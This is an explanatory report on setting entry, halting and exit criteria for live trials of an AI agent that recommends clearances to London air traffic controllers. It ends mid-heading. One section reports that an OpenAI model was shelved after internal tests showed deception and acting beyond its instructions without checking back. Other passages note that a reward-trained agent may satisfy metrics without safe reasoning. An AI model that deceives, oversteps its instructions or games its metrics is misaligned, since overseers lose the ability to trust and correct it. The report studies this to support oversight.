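# Go/no-go criteria and safety thresholds for live trials of AI systems that have no precedent

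## What an oversight board has to decide in a live trial

An operational trial is a time-limited use of a system in real operations to gather evidence for a later decision. Hospitals, transport operators, public agencies and AI companies run such trials when laboratory tests can no longer settle whether a system is fit for use. That question is hardest for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated experience rather than from hand-written rules, because nobody can tell from their code what they will do in a new situation.

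An oversight board has to decide whether a live trial may begin and whether it may continue. The conditions it uses are often called go/no-go criteria. The board has good reason to write them down before the trial starts, because once results come in, people with a stake in the trial can interpret almost any figure favorably. But to write criteria in advance, the board needs some idea of what a good or bad result looks like, and for the first trial of its kind there is no earlier one to consult.

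### Simulation, shadow trial, operational trial, deployment

Organisations use "trial" for several activities that carry very different risks. Asking where the data come from and whether anyone acts on the outputs helps to tell them apart.

| Activity | Data | Outputs | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Recorded or invented traffic | Steer simulated aircraft only | When the developers have learned enough |
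| Shadow trial | Live traffic | Nobody acts on them in the real operation | A comparison with what the staff did |
| Operational trial | Live traffic | Staff may act on them | A verdict, after a limited time |
| Ordinary deployment | Live traffic | Staff may act on them | None planned |

Project Bluebird, a research partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS (the company that controls most of the UK's airspace), has planned a shadow trial in some detail. As Karp and Iannotta describe it in the magazine *Aerospace America*, an AI agent receives the live positions and courses of real aircraft, and its instructions go to digital copies of those aircraft in a simulation. No data go back to the operations room. The researchers then compare the agent's performance with that of the controllers on duty.

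A shadow trial is safe because the agent controls only digital aircraft, but this also limits what the trial can show. Once the agent turns a digital aircraft left where the real one flew straight on, the rest of the digital flight is a prediction, and the comparison with the real flight is only as accurate as the simulation. The trial also can't show how controllers would behave with a recommendation on the screen, because no controller sees one while working.

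The word "live" doesn't reliably show which activity someone means. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, Richard Cannon of NATS uses "live trial" to mean an agent's examination in real time on simulated traffic. Karp and Iannotta use "live trials" to mean the shadow trial.

Operation Blue Skies is an operational trial in NATS airspace in which real aircraft will change altitude. According to the University of Cambridge's *Operation Blue Skies takes off* (2026), it will evaluate AI-driven changes to flight paths over the eastern half of the North Atlantic corridor, intended to avoid contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft. The organisers have kept the trial narrow. The Aerospace Technology Institute's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off* lists minor altitude changes, passed through the usual control channels,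 on roughly 20 to 40 test days in each of two winters and in periods of lower traffic. Limits like these make up a trial's operating envelope, the conditions in which the system may operate during the trial.

### The London sector scenario

A harder case for a board comes from the Alan Turing Institute's case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*. It concerns en route traffic (the high-altitude part of a flight between airports) in one sector, or block of airspace, of the London Area Control Centre. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* that London has 32 basic sectors, which staff merge into between 5 and 15 larger units depending on demand, each normally under a single tactical controller.

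The controller keeps aircraft apart by issuing clearances, which are instructions or permissions to do things such as turn, climb or descend. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) gives the required minimum separation as 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are closer than both minimums at once.

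The agent in the scenario recommends clearances. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The reward favoured keeping aircraft apart and near their planned routes, and discouraged excessive or wavering commands. The agent trained entirely in a digital twin, a simulation of the real airspace that Project Bluebird built from records of over 20 million flights. Training produced a policy, a function that takes in the traffic situation (bearings, distances, height differences, deviations from route) and outputs a recommended turn or change of altitude. The policy is a very small neural network, with about 8,320 adjustable numbers.

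The developers freeze the policy before the trial, so the agent does not keep learning from live traffic. This makes the board's job much easier, because the software is the same in week ten as in week one, and evidence about it from either week applies to the other. The controllers may still change their habits during the trial.

During the trial the agent reads live radar and flight-plan data and shows its recommendation to a supervising controller, who accepts, alters or rejects it. Altering or rejecting a recommendation counts as an override. Only the controller talks to pilots, and the controller remains responsible for every clearance. A dedicated safety officer watches the trial, and a system records each recommendation and the controller's response. Observers from the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, also attend.

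The case study describes a hypothetical situation, which it calls a "plausible near-future scenario", and assumes that the agent has passed an examination that Carvell, Thomas and colleagues adapted from the training of human controllers (*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026).

Project Bluebird is at an earlier stage. At its launch, the University of Exeter described its aim as the first AI system in the world "to control a section of airspace in live trials". The partners later set a nearer goal, a shadow trial planned for 2026. IBTimes UK reported that operational trials with people, lasting several years, would probably follow if the project succeeded. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published account of the shadow trial having run. NATS (2026) announced in January that it had used a platform based on the twin to assess applicants for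 controller training, and the partners have released an open-source version, *BluebirdATC*.

The newest research still takes place in simulation. In November 2026 Procter and colleagues reported on sessions in which controllers watched two agents handle a simulated sector. One agent follows rules and the other optimises plans, so neither is a reinforcement-learning agent like the one in the scenario. The same month, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) wrote in *Trust & Air Traffic Control* that the details of how agents may enter service "remain unspecified". They named two likely forms. In the first, the agent controls the sector under a controller's supervision. In the second, which the London scenario follows, the agent makes recommendations and the controller controls the sector.

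### Five decisions

In the case study, the oversight board defines entry and exit criteria, monitors safety thresholds, and decides whether to continue, modify or halt the trial. It has five decisions to make, including when to start the trial and when to end it.

If the board decides to start the trial, the agent's recommendations will reach a working controller for the first time. The board makes this decision with less evidence than it will have for any later one, because its evidence comes only from simulation and, if one has run, a shadow trial.

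Continuing the trial is a decision, even though it is what happens if nobody does anything. A board that never asks whether the reasons for starting still hold has made that decision by default, and each further week puts more flights through the sector with the agent in use.

The board can also modify the trial, for example by restricting the agent to quieter hours, adding a second controller, or sending the policy back for retraining. The first two change only the conditions around the agent, but retraining changes the agent itself, so results from earlier weeks may no longer apply.

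Halting means pausing the trial or ending it early because something has gone wrong or may have. The case study does not specify who has the authority to order a halt. In London a halt should cause fairly little disruption, since the controller still does the work and can carry on without the recommendations. However, controllers who get used to effective automation can drift from controlling into watching, and then they know the traffic less well when they have to take back control.

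The trial ends when the board reaches a verdict or moves the agent to a wider stage. The verdict can be favourable, unfavourable or inconclusive. The board should state beforehand what follows an inconclusive verdict, because it will be tempted to treat an uneventful trial as a successful one.

To commit itself in advance, a board has to write these decisions as sentences that leave little room for argument. Here is an example with an invented figure: "If controllers override more than 15 of the first 100 recommendations, the board pauses the trial." The metric is the quantity measured, which here is the number of overrides in the first 100 recommendations. The threshold is 15. The criterion is the condition that the metric exceeds the threshold, and the decision rule is the whole sentence, which ties that condition to an action.

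People often use "metric", "threshold" and "criterion" interchangeably, and when they do, they usually leave out something the board has to decide. A board that has agreed to "monitor overrides" has only a metric. If it also agrees that 15 overrides are too many, it has a threshold, but it still needs a rule for what happens when the count reaches that number. Criteria are named after the decisions they serve. An entry criterion must be met before live use begins. A halting criterion pauses or ends the trial, and an exit criterion brings it to a verdict or moves it to a wider stage.

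### Three things that "no precedent" can mean

It is hard to say where the figure of 15 comes from because, according to the case study's entry on the board, "No precedent exists for RL agent trials in live ATC" (reinforcement-learning agents in live air traffic control). This claim applies only to learned agents that recommend clearances to a controller who is handling real aircraft. AI itself is not new to air traffic management. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports on an $875 million push by the US Federal Aviation Administration to make American airspace more efficient.

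Even in that narrow form the phrase runs together three separate lacks.

Nobody knows how often a controller and an agent working together lose separation between aircraft, whether per thousand flight hours or by any other measure of exposure (the amount of operation in which harm could occur). NATS has nearly continuous data on its traffic from 2016 onwards, so a board can establish a baseline for the existing operation's performance, but those data describe controllers working without the agent.

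Also, no one has shown that any indicator predicts harm. One candidate comes from the agent's second network, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from the present situation. A sudden drop in this estimate might serve as a warning. But a low estimate does not mean that the agent is about to fail, and according to the case study, its relation to a notion like safety margin would need empirical validation. Controllers' overrides are another candidate, but they are no more reliable. Procter and colleagues found that an agent can behave safely and still lose controllers' trust because it falls short of their standards of good controlling. Controllers in their sessions complained, for instance, of an agent that kept steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. Controllers could therefore override a safe agent often, and they could rarely override a dangerous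 one if they came to rely on it and stopped checking.

There is no accepted standard for a pass, and the UK has no established regulatory route for putting such an agent into live use. Pepper and colleagues note that regulators have begun to publish high-level principles for machine learning in air traffic management, but not detailed standards. They compared the descent times of real and simulated Boeing 737-800s and found a distance of 31.8 seconds between the two distributions. They acknowledge that such distances are hard to interpret, but say the figures would let a developer demonstrate compliance in future with a regulator's thresholds, which do not yet exist.

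A system can have one of these three gaps without the other two. Procter and Rouncefield describe tools that air traffic controllers already use to detect conflicts between aircraft from the clearances issued. A provider abroad might have run a new tool of this sort for ten years, logged every loss of separation, and established that late alerts reliably come before them. If the tool is then tried in a country whose regulator has never said how many late alerts are tolerable, the board there can forecast the trial's results fairly well and knows which early sign to watch, but it cannot say whether the tool has passed. Another ten years of logs would not help, because there is no agreement about how much risk is acceptable.

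If the board has its standard but lacks the knowledge about late alerts, the problem shifts to the decision to halt. The board can start the trial with some confidence and judge the tool at the end by counting losses of separation, but it has no warning that would let it halt the trial before one occurs. The division is therefore valid in the sense that different gaps impair different decisions and need different remedies.

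They are not fully independent, however. Showing that an indicator predicts harm requires a record of harm, so a system without a record will usually have no proven indicator either, unless its developers can borrow one from a similar system and justify the comparison. The London agent has all three lacks.

### Two ways for a criterion to go wrong

Whatever threshold the board picks, the rule can stop a safe trial or let a dangerous one continue. An example with invented numbers shows how these two errors are connected. Suppose that controllers override a safe agent's recommendations 10 percent of the time, mostly over matters of style, and a dangerous agent's 20 percent of the time. Suppose also that each recommendation is independent of the others, which is only roughly true in real traffic.

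Under the rule above, with its threshold of 15 in the first 100 recommendations, the board would stop the safe agent by chance about 4 percent of the time and miss the dangerous one about 13 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to 12 would reduce the chance of missing the dangerous agent to 2.5 percent, but the board would then stop the safe one about 20 percent of the time. With a fixed amount of data, changing the threshold to make one error rarer makes the other more common.

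More data can make the board less likely to stop a safe agent or continue with a dangerous one. If the board waits for 400 recommendations instead of 100, and stops the trial if controllers override more than 60 of them (still 15 percent), the chance of each error falls below 1 percent. But a dangerous agent will then have advised on four times as many clearances before the board acts. Simulation and shadow trials supply data without that exposure, but they leave out the working controller's response, which this metric measures.

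The two errors also have different consequences. A needless halt in London wastes staff time and delays evidence that the regulator wants, and several in a row may lead everyone to treat the criteria as a nuisance. A missed danger puts aircraft at risk. That is a reason to lean towards caution, but a board that cared only about missed dangers would never start a trial and would learn nothing about the agent in use. How cautious to be depends on the decision. During the trial, a missed danger affects one sector, with a safety officer watching. At the end, a mistaken decision to expand could spread the same fault to the other 31 sectors.

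## What must be shown before live use begins

Entry criteria turn the evidence from simulation and any shadow trial into claims that someone can check before the first recommendation reaches a working controller. The London board needs claims about whether the agent can do the job, whether the simulation used to test it is close enough to real traffic, whether the people supervising it are ready, and whether the sector can return to ordinary working at any moment.

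The claims depend on one another, since a pass in an unrealistic simulator shows little and even a good agent needs a controller who notices its mistakes. But the board should settle each claim separately, because establishing one doesn't establish the others. Most of the published evidence concerns the agent's competence.

### An examination borrowed from trainee controllers

The London agent's examination is called Machine Basic Training. As *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* explains, NATS and its partners adapted it from Area Basic, the five-month course that all new trainee controllers take at the NATS college. Trainees study in the classroom and work through about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway, with someone playing the pilots. Instructors grade them on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring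 sectors, communication, and human factors such as resilience after a mistake.

The team held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors over a year to work out which parts of the practical test a machine could take. They started from 39 objectives that the college tests in practical exercises and can trace to UK regulation. They kept safety, controlling, planning and coordination, but dropped communication because the agent sends its clearances to the simulator as data rather than by radio. They left human factors for later work.

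Developers can let their agents practise on the course's ordinary exercises as often as they like. The team reserves other exercises for the examination, as the college does with human trainees. An instructor watches the agent handle three of these hidden exercises, each 30 minutes long. The instructor writes a report on each run and grades each of the four competencies as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent needs a satisfactory mark in all four to pass.

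No fixed number of errors fails a candidate. The assessor looks into every grade below "fully achieved", will probably forgive a small isolated slip, and may fail a candidate for a recurring flaw. Because much depends on judgement, a board would want to know whether different instructors judge the same run the same way.

Carvell and colleagues measured how closely instructors agreed when scoring 19 scenarios, a mixture of trainees' runs and agents' runs. At least seven instructors scored each scenario independently. The mean Spearman's rho, which measures how similarly two instructors rank the runs, was 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. With seven or eight raters, either figure can be calculated almost exactly from the other, so they amount to a single piece of evidence. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random,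 agreement fell far below these values. The instructors scored machines about as consistently as they scored people.

Chance therefore doesn't explain the agreement, but 0.59 is still too low to treat instructors as interchangeable. The figures also describe instructors' scores for single runs, whereas a pass depends on one assessor's reading of three reports. With little extra effort, a board could ask two or three assessors to reach the final verdict independently and require them to agree on Safety.

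### What Hawk and Falcon scored

Two prototype agents have taken the examination. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials, interviews with experts and discussions with instructors. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the aircraft's planned paths to find efficient ones that satisfy its constraints. Both took the examination in January 2025. Hawk's developers then revised the agent, and it took the examination again in August.

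| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon did well on Coordination in January because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan. Hawk had no such constraint, and the assessor found three cases where an aircraft did not reach its exit level. By August every aircraft reached its exit level. The developers had also changed Hawk's logic so that it identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance.

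The developers made these changes after reading the assessor's comments on the hidden exercises, so those exercises were no longer really hidden. A board that allows retakes should therefore set new exercises each time, which may be difficult. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* of the digital twin (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing an agent on all 12 versions of the assessment that the college can give to trainees. Using all 12 would provide much better evidence than using three, but would leave none for a second attempt.

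Neither Hawk nor Falcon was trained by reinforcement learning. Pepper and colleagues count five mature agents developed in the twin, including reinforcement-learning ones, but only the rules-based and optimisation agents took part in the two rounds of 2025. The results are therefore not direct evidence about an agent like the one in London, which would also have to be improved differently. Hawk's developers could find the rule behind a missed exit level and rewrite it, but a trained policy contains no such rule. Its developers would have to retrain it, which can break something that worked before.

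### Why Hawk failed on Safety

The assessor commented that Hawk kept aircraft separated throughout, but also recorded six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance. The assessor commented that Falcon had no losses of separation either, but had not ensured safety in several situations.

The college teaches trainees that to "ensure" separation is to issue clearances that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. Suppose an aircraft needs to climb through the level of another aircraft whose path it will cross. The controller could clear it to climb all the way, having worked out that it will be well above the other by the time they cross. But if the aircraft is heavy, or its pilot is slow to respond, it may reach the crossing point at the wrong height, and the controller then has to step in. The safer method is to stop the climb 1,000 feet below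 the other aircraft and clear the rest once the two have passed, which keeps them separated even if the radio fails in the meantime.

Counting losses of separation can't distinguish these methods when the aircraft happens to climb well. A small gamble will usually succeed in 90 minutes of simulated traffic, and a clean record that short is almost no evidence about rare accidents. Gambling is also unusually easy in the examination because, as Keane and colleagues note, the college's simulations lack the unknowns, such as an aircraft's weight, that make real flights hard to predict. An agent that relies on exact forecasts will rarely go wrong there, so an instructor has to grade the method to catch the habit.

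Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's August result as close to a passing grade, and it was satisfactory in three of the four competencies. If the college had scored each satisfactory mark as 1 and each unsatisfactory mark as 0, and set the pass mark at an average of 0.7, Hawk would have passed with 0.75 even if its developers had not fixed the unsafe clearances. Under the all-must-pass rule, better planning can't make up for aircraft that stay apart by luck.

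Under this rule, each extra competency gives a sound agent another chance to fail by mistake. If assessors wrongly fail a sound agent on any one competency 5 percent of the time, and these mistakes are independent, the agent will fail a four-part examination about 19 percent of the time and an eight-part one about 34 percent of the time. A board would do well to reserve the rule for competencies it would refuse to trade for better performance elsewhere, and to use a looser criterion for things like fuel burn.

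### How close the simulation has to be

The examination runs in Project Bluebird's digital twin, but the exercises come from the college's own simulator, so the researchers had to check that they still worked as intended in the twin. Each exercise contains conflicts that instructors set up by hand. If an aircraft's simulated path in the twin were a few miles off course, one of those conflicts could disappear or a new one could appear.

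The researchers took the clearances that trainees had issued in the college simulator, fed them into the twin at the same moments, and compared the aircraft positions in the two. College instructors suggested a maximum acceptable error of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically, half the separation standard in each case. They judged that smaller errors were unlikely to alter the set of conflicts in an exercise. In the three hidden exercises, between 92 and 100 percent of aircraft stayed within the threshold, and the researchers checked the others by hand for conflicts gained or lost. The mean errors were about a quarter of a nautical mile horizontally and less than 40 feet vertically.

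That seems a sensible way to choose the figure, but it makes the figure specific to the purpose it was chosen for. If two aircraft are each misplaced by 2.5 miles in opposite directions, the distance between them can be wrong by 5 miles, which is the entire minimum separation. The instructors could accept this error in exercises whose conflicts they knew, but it is too large for a board judging whether a particular clearance left enough room between real aircraft.

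The comparison also leaves out real traffic, because it sets one simulator against another. Pepper and colleagues separately tested the twin's single best prediction against a week of real flight data from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the mean error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the industry's standard model. This is a big improvement, but the error is still large. An aircraft that kept descending 566 feet per minute faster than predicted would use up the vertical minimum in less than two minutes. But errors need not persist in one direction, and the twin can also generate a range of possible paths instead of a single prediction.

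For single predictions, Keane and colleagues require the twin to at least beat the standard model. They have no fixed failure threshold for the range of simulated paths, but as a starting point they check whether the real and simulated distributions look similar. They don't yet claim that the twin is assured even for its present use in training and testing agents. They write that operational use would require stricter thresholds, a search for failure modes, and possibly measures of extreme error instead of average error.

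The London board would therefore need a fidelity criterion of its own. It could take a sample of close encounters from the sector's radar records, simulate each from a few minutes earlier, and require the twin to match the record on which pairs of aircraft stayed apart. The sample should come from the same season as the trial, because the twin's model of aircraft performance is based on flights between July and September 2019.

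### Can an examination for people test a machine?

Even in a perfect simulator, three half-hour exercises would test only a tiny sample of what a controller has to deal with. That may be enough for people, because a person who has one of the necessary abilities usually has the others. A trainee who can resolve a crossing conflict also knows what a thunderstorm is and will hesitate if a pilot's reply makes no sense. An agent may have learned only to resolve the conflict, so it could fail in a situation that no instructor would think of testing, because no trainee has ever got it wrong.

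The team's changes to the examination give this objection some force. They excluded the written and oral tests on subjects such as aviation law and fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, and they let developers switch off the wind if an agent can't handle it. Pepper and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods, if trained on perfectly predictable traffic, learn the exact paths and then do poorly on real traffic. The examination might not expose this weakness, because its traffic is so predictable. A human who passes Area Basic only moves on to advanced training, whereas the London agent would go on to advise on real aircraft.

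Carvell and colleagues can point out that instructors score machines as consistently as they score people, which suggests that the instructors can recognise faults in both. But only later performance could show whether a machine with good scores will control traffic well. A better reply is that the examination doesn't have to be the only evidence, because shadow running and deliberate tests at the edge of the operating envelope can cover part of what it misses.

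In a few weeks of shadow trial, the agent would face far more situations in real traffic than any set of exercises contains, including many that instructors would never have thought to write. The trial would also test the data supply. Live data reach the twin through different pipelines from the historical records, and the twin has to use weather forecasts, whereas historical replays can use a later reconstruction of the weather. Keane and colleagues would check the live values against historical ones and trigger a warning if the data arrived too late. The twin also can't yet reproduce everything controllers do. For instance, it doesn't support holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at a certain speed or faster as one to fly at exactly that speed. A shadow trial would show how often such gaps matter in the sector.

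A shadow trial used as an entry test also needs a pass mark. The board might ask the system to run for a stated number of hours, in both busy and quiet periods, without making a recommendation that a panel of controllers judges unsafe. Differing from the controller on duty shouldn't count as a failure in itself, since two good controllers may well solve the same conflict differently. The board should also be wary of fixing the start date first. Richard Cannon of NATS told *Aerospace America* that, with the digital twin in place, testing and validating agents can take "a matter of months", but Hawk failed its first examination and failed again seven months later.

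Most live traffic is ordinary, so a shadow trial will contain few extreme cases, but testers can create them in simulation. Suppose the board intends to let the agent advise on up to 12 aircraft at a time, in winds below a certain speed and away from storms. The testers would run it with 12 aircraft and with 13, with winds just over the limit, with unusually slow climbs, and with pilots who mishear a clearance. The twin can already simulate misheard clearances. It runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so the testers could try thousands of combinations.

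The board has to define the envelope precisely enough for a computer to check it. Keane and colleagues raise the possibility of grouping the recorded traffic into clusters and drawing a tight boundary around each. Traffic outside every boundary is unlike anything in the records. If such traffic appeared in live operation, the twin could alert the agent that its predictions were no longer trustworthy, and an agent in control could hand control back. An agent that only advises could stop showing recommendations.

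Probing is limited because records are thinnest at the edge of the envelope, so the simulation is probably least accurate where the testers most need it.

### Ready to supervise, and ready to carry on alone

The agent controls the sector alone in Machine Basic Training, but in the London scenario a controller has to judge every recommendation. The board therefore needs evidence that the controller will spot a bad recommendation in time to reject it.

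The board can use the twin to get this evidence before live use. Its radar display resembles the one controllers use in operations, and they can watch an agent at work, take control of individual aircraft and replay the session afterwards. The board could have each supervising controller work through several simulated sessions in which testers have hidden a few unsafe recommendations among many good ones. To meet the entry criterion, the controller would have to reject every unsafe one. The unsafe recommendations should be rare, because if half were bad, controllers would be more alert than they will be in week six of the trial, when the last several hundred have been fine.

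These sessions would also show whether controllers can follow the agent's reasons. Keane and colleagues point out that an assessor watching in real time can't use every branch of an agent's decision tree, but benefits from seeing which aircraft influenced a decision. The same is probably true of a supervising controller, who has even less time.

The controller must also be able to manage without the agent if it fails or the board halts the trial. Fail-safe clearances help here too, because they keep aircraft apart with no further instructions and so give the controller some time to take stock. But suppose the controller has accepted a climb that is safe only if the aircraft turns in two minutes, and the agent disappears before recommending the turn. The controller has only those two minutes to discover and solve the problem. Hawk lost its Safety mark because of this fault, which would also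 make it harder to switch off.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, an agent that checks for this problem in advance. Mallard simulates its plan many times under varying conditions, including the aircraft already in the sector and those expected within 15 minutes. It also runs each variation forward for 15 minutes, assuming nobody gives further instructions. Its designers chose these periods to match how far ahead controllers typically look and what loss-of-communication procedures require.

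A board could use the 15 minutes in its own criterion. It would pick random moments from the shadow trial, suppose that all instructions stopped, and check whether any pair of aircraft would lose separation in the next 15 minutes. It should first apply the same test to controllers working without the agent, who may not always pass it either. This test covers only the state of the traffic. To learn whether the controller can cope without the agent, testers would have to switch it off without warning in a busy simulated session.

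### Limiting exposure in advance

The board may be satisfied on all of these points and still be wrong about the agent. The expected harm then depends on how often the agent causes trouble, how serious the trouble is, and how much of the operation is exposed to it. Nobody knows before the trial how often the agent will cause trouble, but the board can decide how much of the operation to expose and choose conditions in which mistakes are easier to correct.

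The partners in Operation Blue Skies, the contrail trial over the North Atlantic, have limited exposure by keeping to small altitude changes in quieter periods and testing on only some of the available days. That share is between a sixth and a third if the test days that the Aerospace Technology Institute lists for each winter all fall between November and February. NATS is responsible for the safety assessment and for training the controllers, and the airlines will learn the planned start and end dates beforehand. Testing in winter gives up little, because a significant share of the contrail warming from this airspace occurs then.

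Starting in low traffic makes the trial safer, but the results may not hold for busy periods, and the board will face that problem when it considers a wider stage. Operation Blue Skies also has an easier task than the London board. Its AI models only predict where aircraft will form warming contrails, so if a prediction is wrong, an aircraft may burn some extra fuel or leave a contrail that it could have avoided. The London agent's errors would affect the separation between aircraft. A short trial would reduce the number of errors but not their seriousness, so the board should also look for a period when traffic is light enough to give a controller several minutes to correct a bad clearance.

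### Refusing a more capable system

Entry criteria are of little use if the board waives them for an impressive system. In September 2026 OpenAI had a model that was more capable than its predecessor but had done badly in safety tests. It had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but dropped the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story based on Wall Street Journal reporting. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

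OpenAI confirmed that the model it shelved "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Both faults make a model harder to supervise, because people can't rely on what a deceptive model tells them and lose the chance to object when a model doesn't check back. Greater skill at working alone doesn't compensate for either fault and, if anything, makes both more dangerous, because people will leave such a model alone for longer.

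The decision shows that a developer can hold back its own product shortly before a planned launch. It is weaker evidence that entry criteria work. Outsiders can't tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results. A bar set in advance might also stop the next model, but if the company's leaders just made a good decision on the day, outsiders have less reason to expect another.

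On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI also published some early guidelines. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats this as a goal and acknowledges that such arguments will be difficult to make as rigorous for AI models as they are in aviation.

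OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with alignment testing at the internal stage. Testing at that stage matters because a company's own staff may use a model for real work long before the public can. A criterion that applies only at public release comes too late for this first live use.

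## Which safety, efficiency and procedural metrics are suitable

Once recommendations reach a working controller, the board will have more figures than it can use. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* calls for continuous monitoring against "safety, efficiency, and procedural metrics", but the board still has to choose which of these can support a decision.

### Five tests for a metric

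A metric is suitable for a decision rule to the extent that:

1. it occurs often enough to count within the trial;
2. it tracks the harm that the board wants to prevent;
3. it arrives in time for the board to act;
4. the board can attribute it to the agent, and not to the weather, a neighbouring sector or the controller;
5. it is hard to satisfy without being safe.

No metric for the London trial does well on all five. Losses of separation are close to the harm, but the trial will probably produce few or none. There could be hundreds of overrides, but many will have nothing to do with safety. The board will therefore need several metrics with different weaknesses.

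The last test matters more for a learned agent than for most equipment, because training pushes the agent towards whatever its reward measures. The London agent's reward covers route deviation and the number of commands, so good figures on either show mainly that the training worked. One of the engineers' concerns in the case study is that reward-driven behaviour may satisfy metrics "without genuinely safe reasoning".

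A badly chosen unit can flatter an agent even without training. Suppose experts judge 5 of the agent's 500 recommendations unsafe, or 1 percent. If the developers now set the agent to recommend 500 routine returns to the planned route as well, the rate halves, although the sector has seen the same five unsafe recommendations. Counting them per 100 conflicts avoids this. (A conflict is a pair of aircraft that will come too close unless someone acts.)

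| Metric | Unit | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation | Per 1,000 flight hours | Aircraft actually came too close | Too rare; a clean record may be luck |
| Conflict alerts | Per 1,000 flight hours | Aircraft were on course to come too close | Depends on the margin the agent aims for; some alerts are false |
| Unsafe recommendations, as judged by experts | Per 100 conflicts | The agent's own technique | Experts disagree, and may judge by the outcome |
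| Conflicts with no timely recommendation | Per 100 conflicts | What the agent overlooks | A quick controller may act before the agent would have |
| Overrides | Per 100 recommendations, by size of change | Disagreement between controller and agent | Mixes safety with style; falls if controllers stop checking |
| Delay | Minutes per flight | Whether traffic keeps moving | Weather and other sectors cause much of it |
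| Fuel burn | Kilograms per flight, against similar flights | Timely climbs and direct routes | The next sector may pay for the saving |
| Route deviation | Nautical miles | Unnecessary steering | Part of the agent's reward; a detour may be the safe choice |
| Agreed exit levels met | Percent of aircraft | Whether neighbours get the traffic they expect | An aircraft can reach its level by an unsafe path |
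| Departures from the controllers' manual | Per 100 recommendations | Whether the advice is usable | Much good controlling is a matter of judgement |
| Instructions | Number per aircraft; minutes before the conflict | Fussy or late control | Bundling commands lowers the number |
| Controller workload | Rating from 1 to 10 | Strain | A low rating can mean that attention has drifted |
| Input-data quality | Percent of recommendations made on late or missing data | Whether the agent saw the real traffic | Prompt data can still be wrong |
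| Unfamiliar traffic | Percent of time outside the recorded range | Whether earlier evidence still applies | The detector may miss what is new |

### Events that come before an accident

The board should investigate every loss of separation, but it can't wait for one before acting. It has to rely on precursor events, which are more frequent and less serious. In London these events follow a rough sequence. A controller accepts an unsafe recommendation, which puts two aircraft on converging paths. An automatic conflict alert sounds, and if nobody resolves the conflict, the aircraft lose separation. Events early in the sequence give the most warning, but most of them don't lead to a loss of separation.

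A precursor is valid if a change in its rate indicates a change in the rate of the harm. Past records can make a precursor look valid when it isn't. For example, busy weeks have more conflict alerts and more losses of separation, so the two would rise and fall together even if, among equally busy weeks, those with more alerts had no more losses. The board should therefore check whether alerts and losses are still correlated among periods with similar traffic.

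Even a real link between alerts and danger can also stop holding once the agent is introduced. Suppose that controllers usually leave 8 nautical miles between crossing aircraft and the agent aims for 6. Alerts will probably increase, even if the agent keeps to 6 miles very accurately. An agent that aimed for 10 could produce fewer alerts while occasionally missing a conflict. Differences of this size have occurred in simulations. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested machine-learned advice on controllers in Italy and Sweden. The reinforcement-learning system aimed for about 7 miles in the Italian simulations and over 10 in the Swedish ones, because the researchers had given it different options to choose from. An alert count would have reflected that design choice as well as any danger.

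Keane and colleagues suggest weighting some metrics partly by how well they correlate with the grades instructors give in Basic Training. That may be the best check available before a trial, but it ties the metrics to expert opinion rather than to accidents. If instructors all overlook the same problem, metrics weighted this way will miss it too.

Among the precursors, unsafe recommendations seem the most useful. They reflect only the agent's performance, since experts can judge them as they stood before the controller acted. Experts also judge the method, as the assessor did with Hawk. However, the agent may make thousands of recommendations, which would take experts too long to review. Keane and colleagues propose an automatic check that projects the aircraft forward with generous allowances for uncertainty and tests whether separation would hold with no further intervention. A computer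 could run this check on every recommendation, and experts could examine all those that fail and a random sample of the rest.

### A controller rejects an unsafe recommendation and nothing happens

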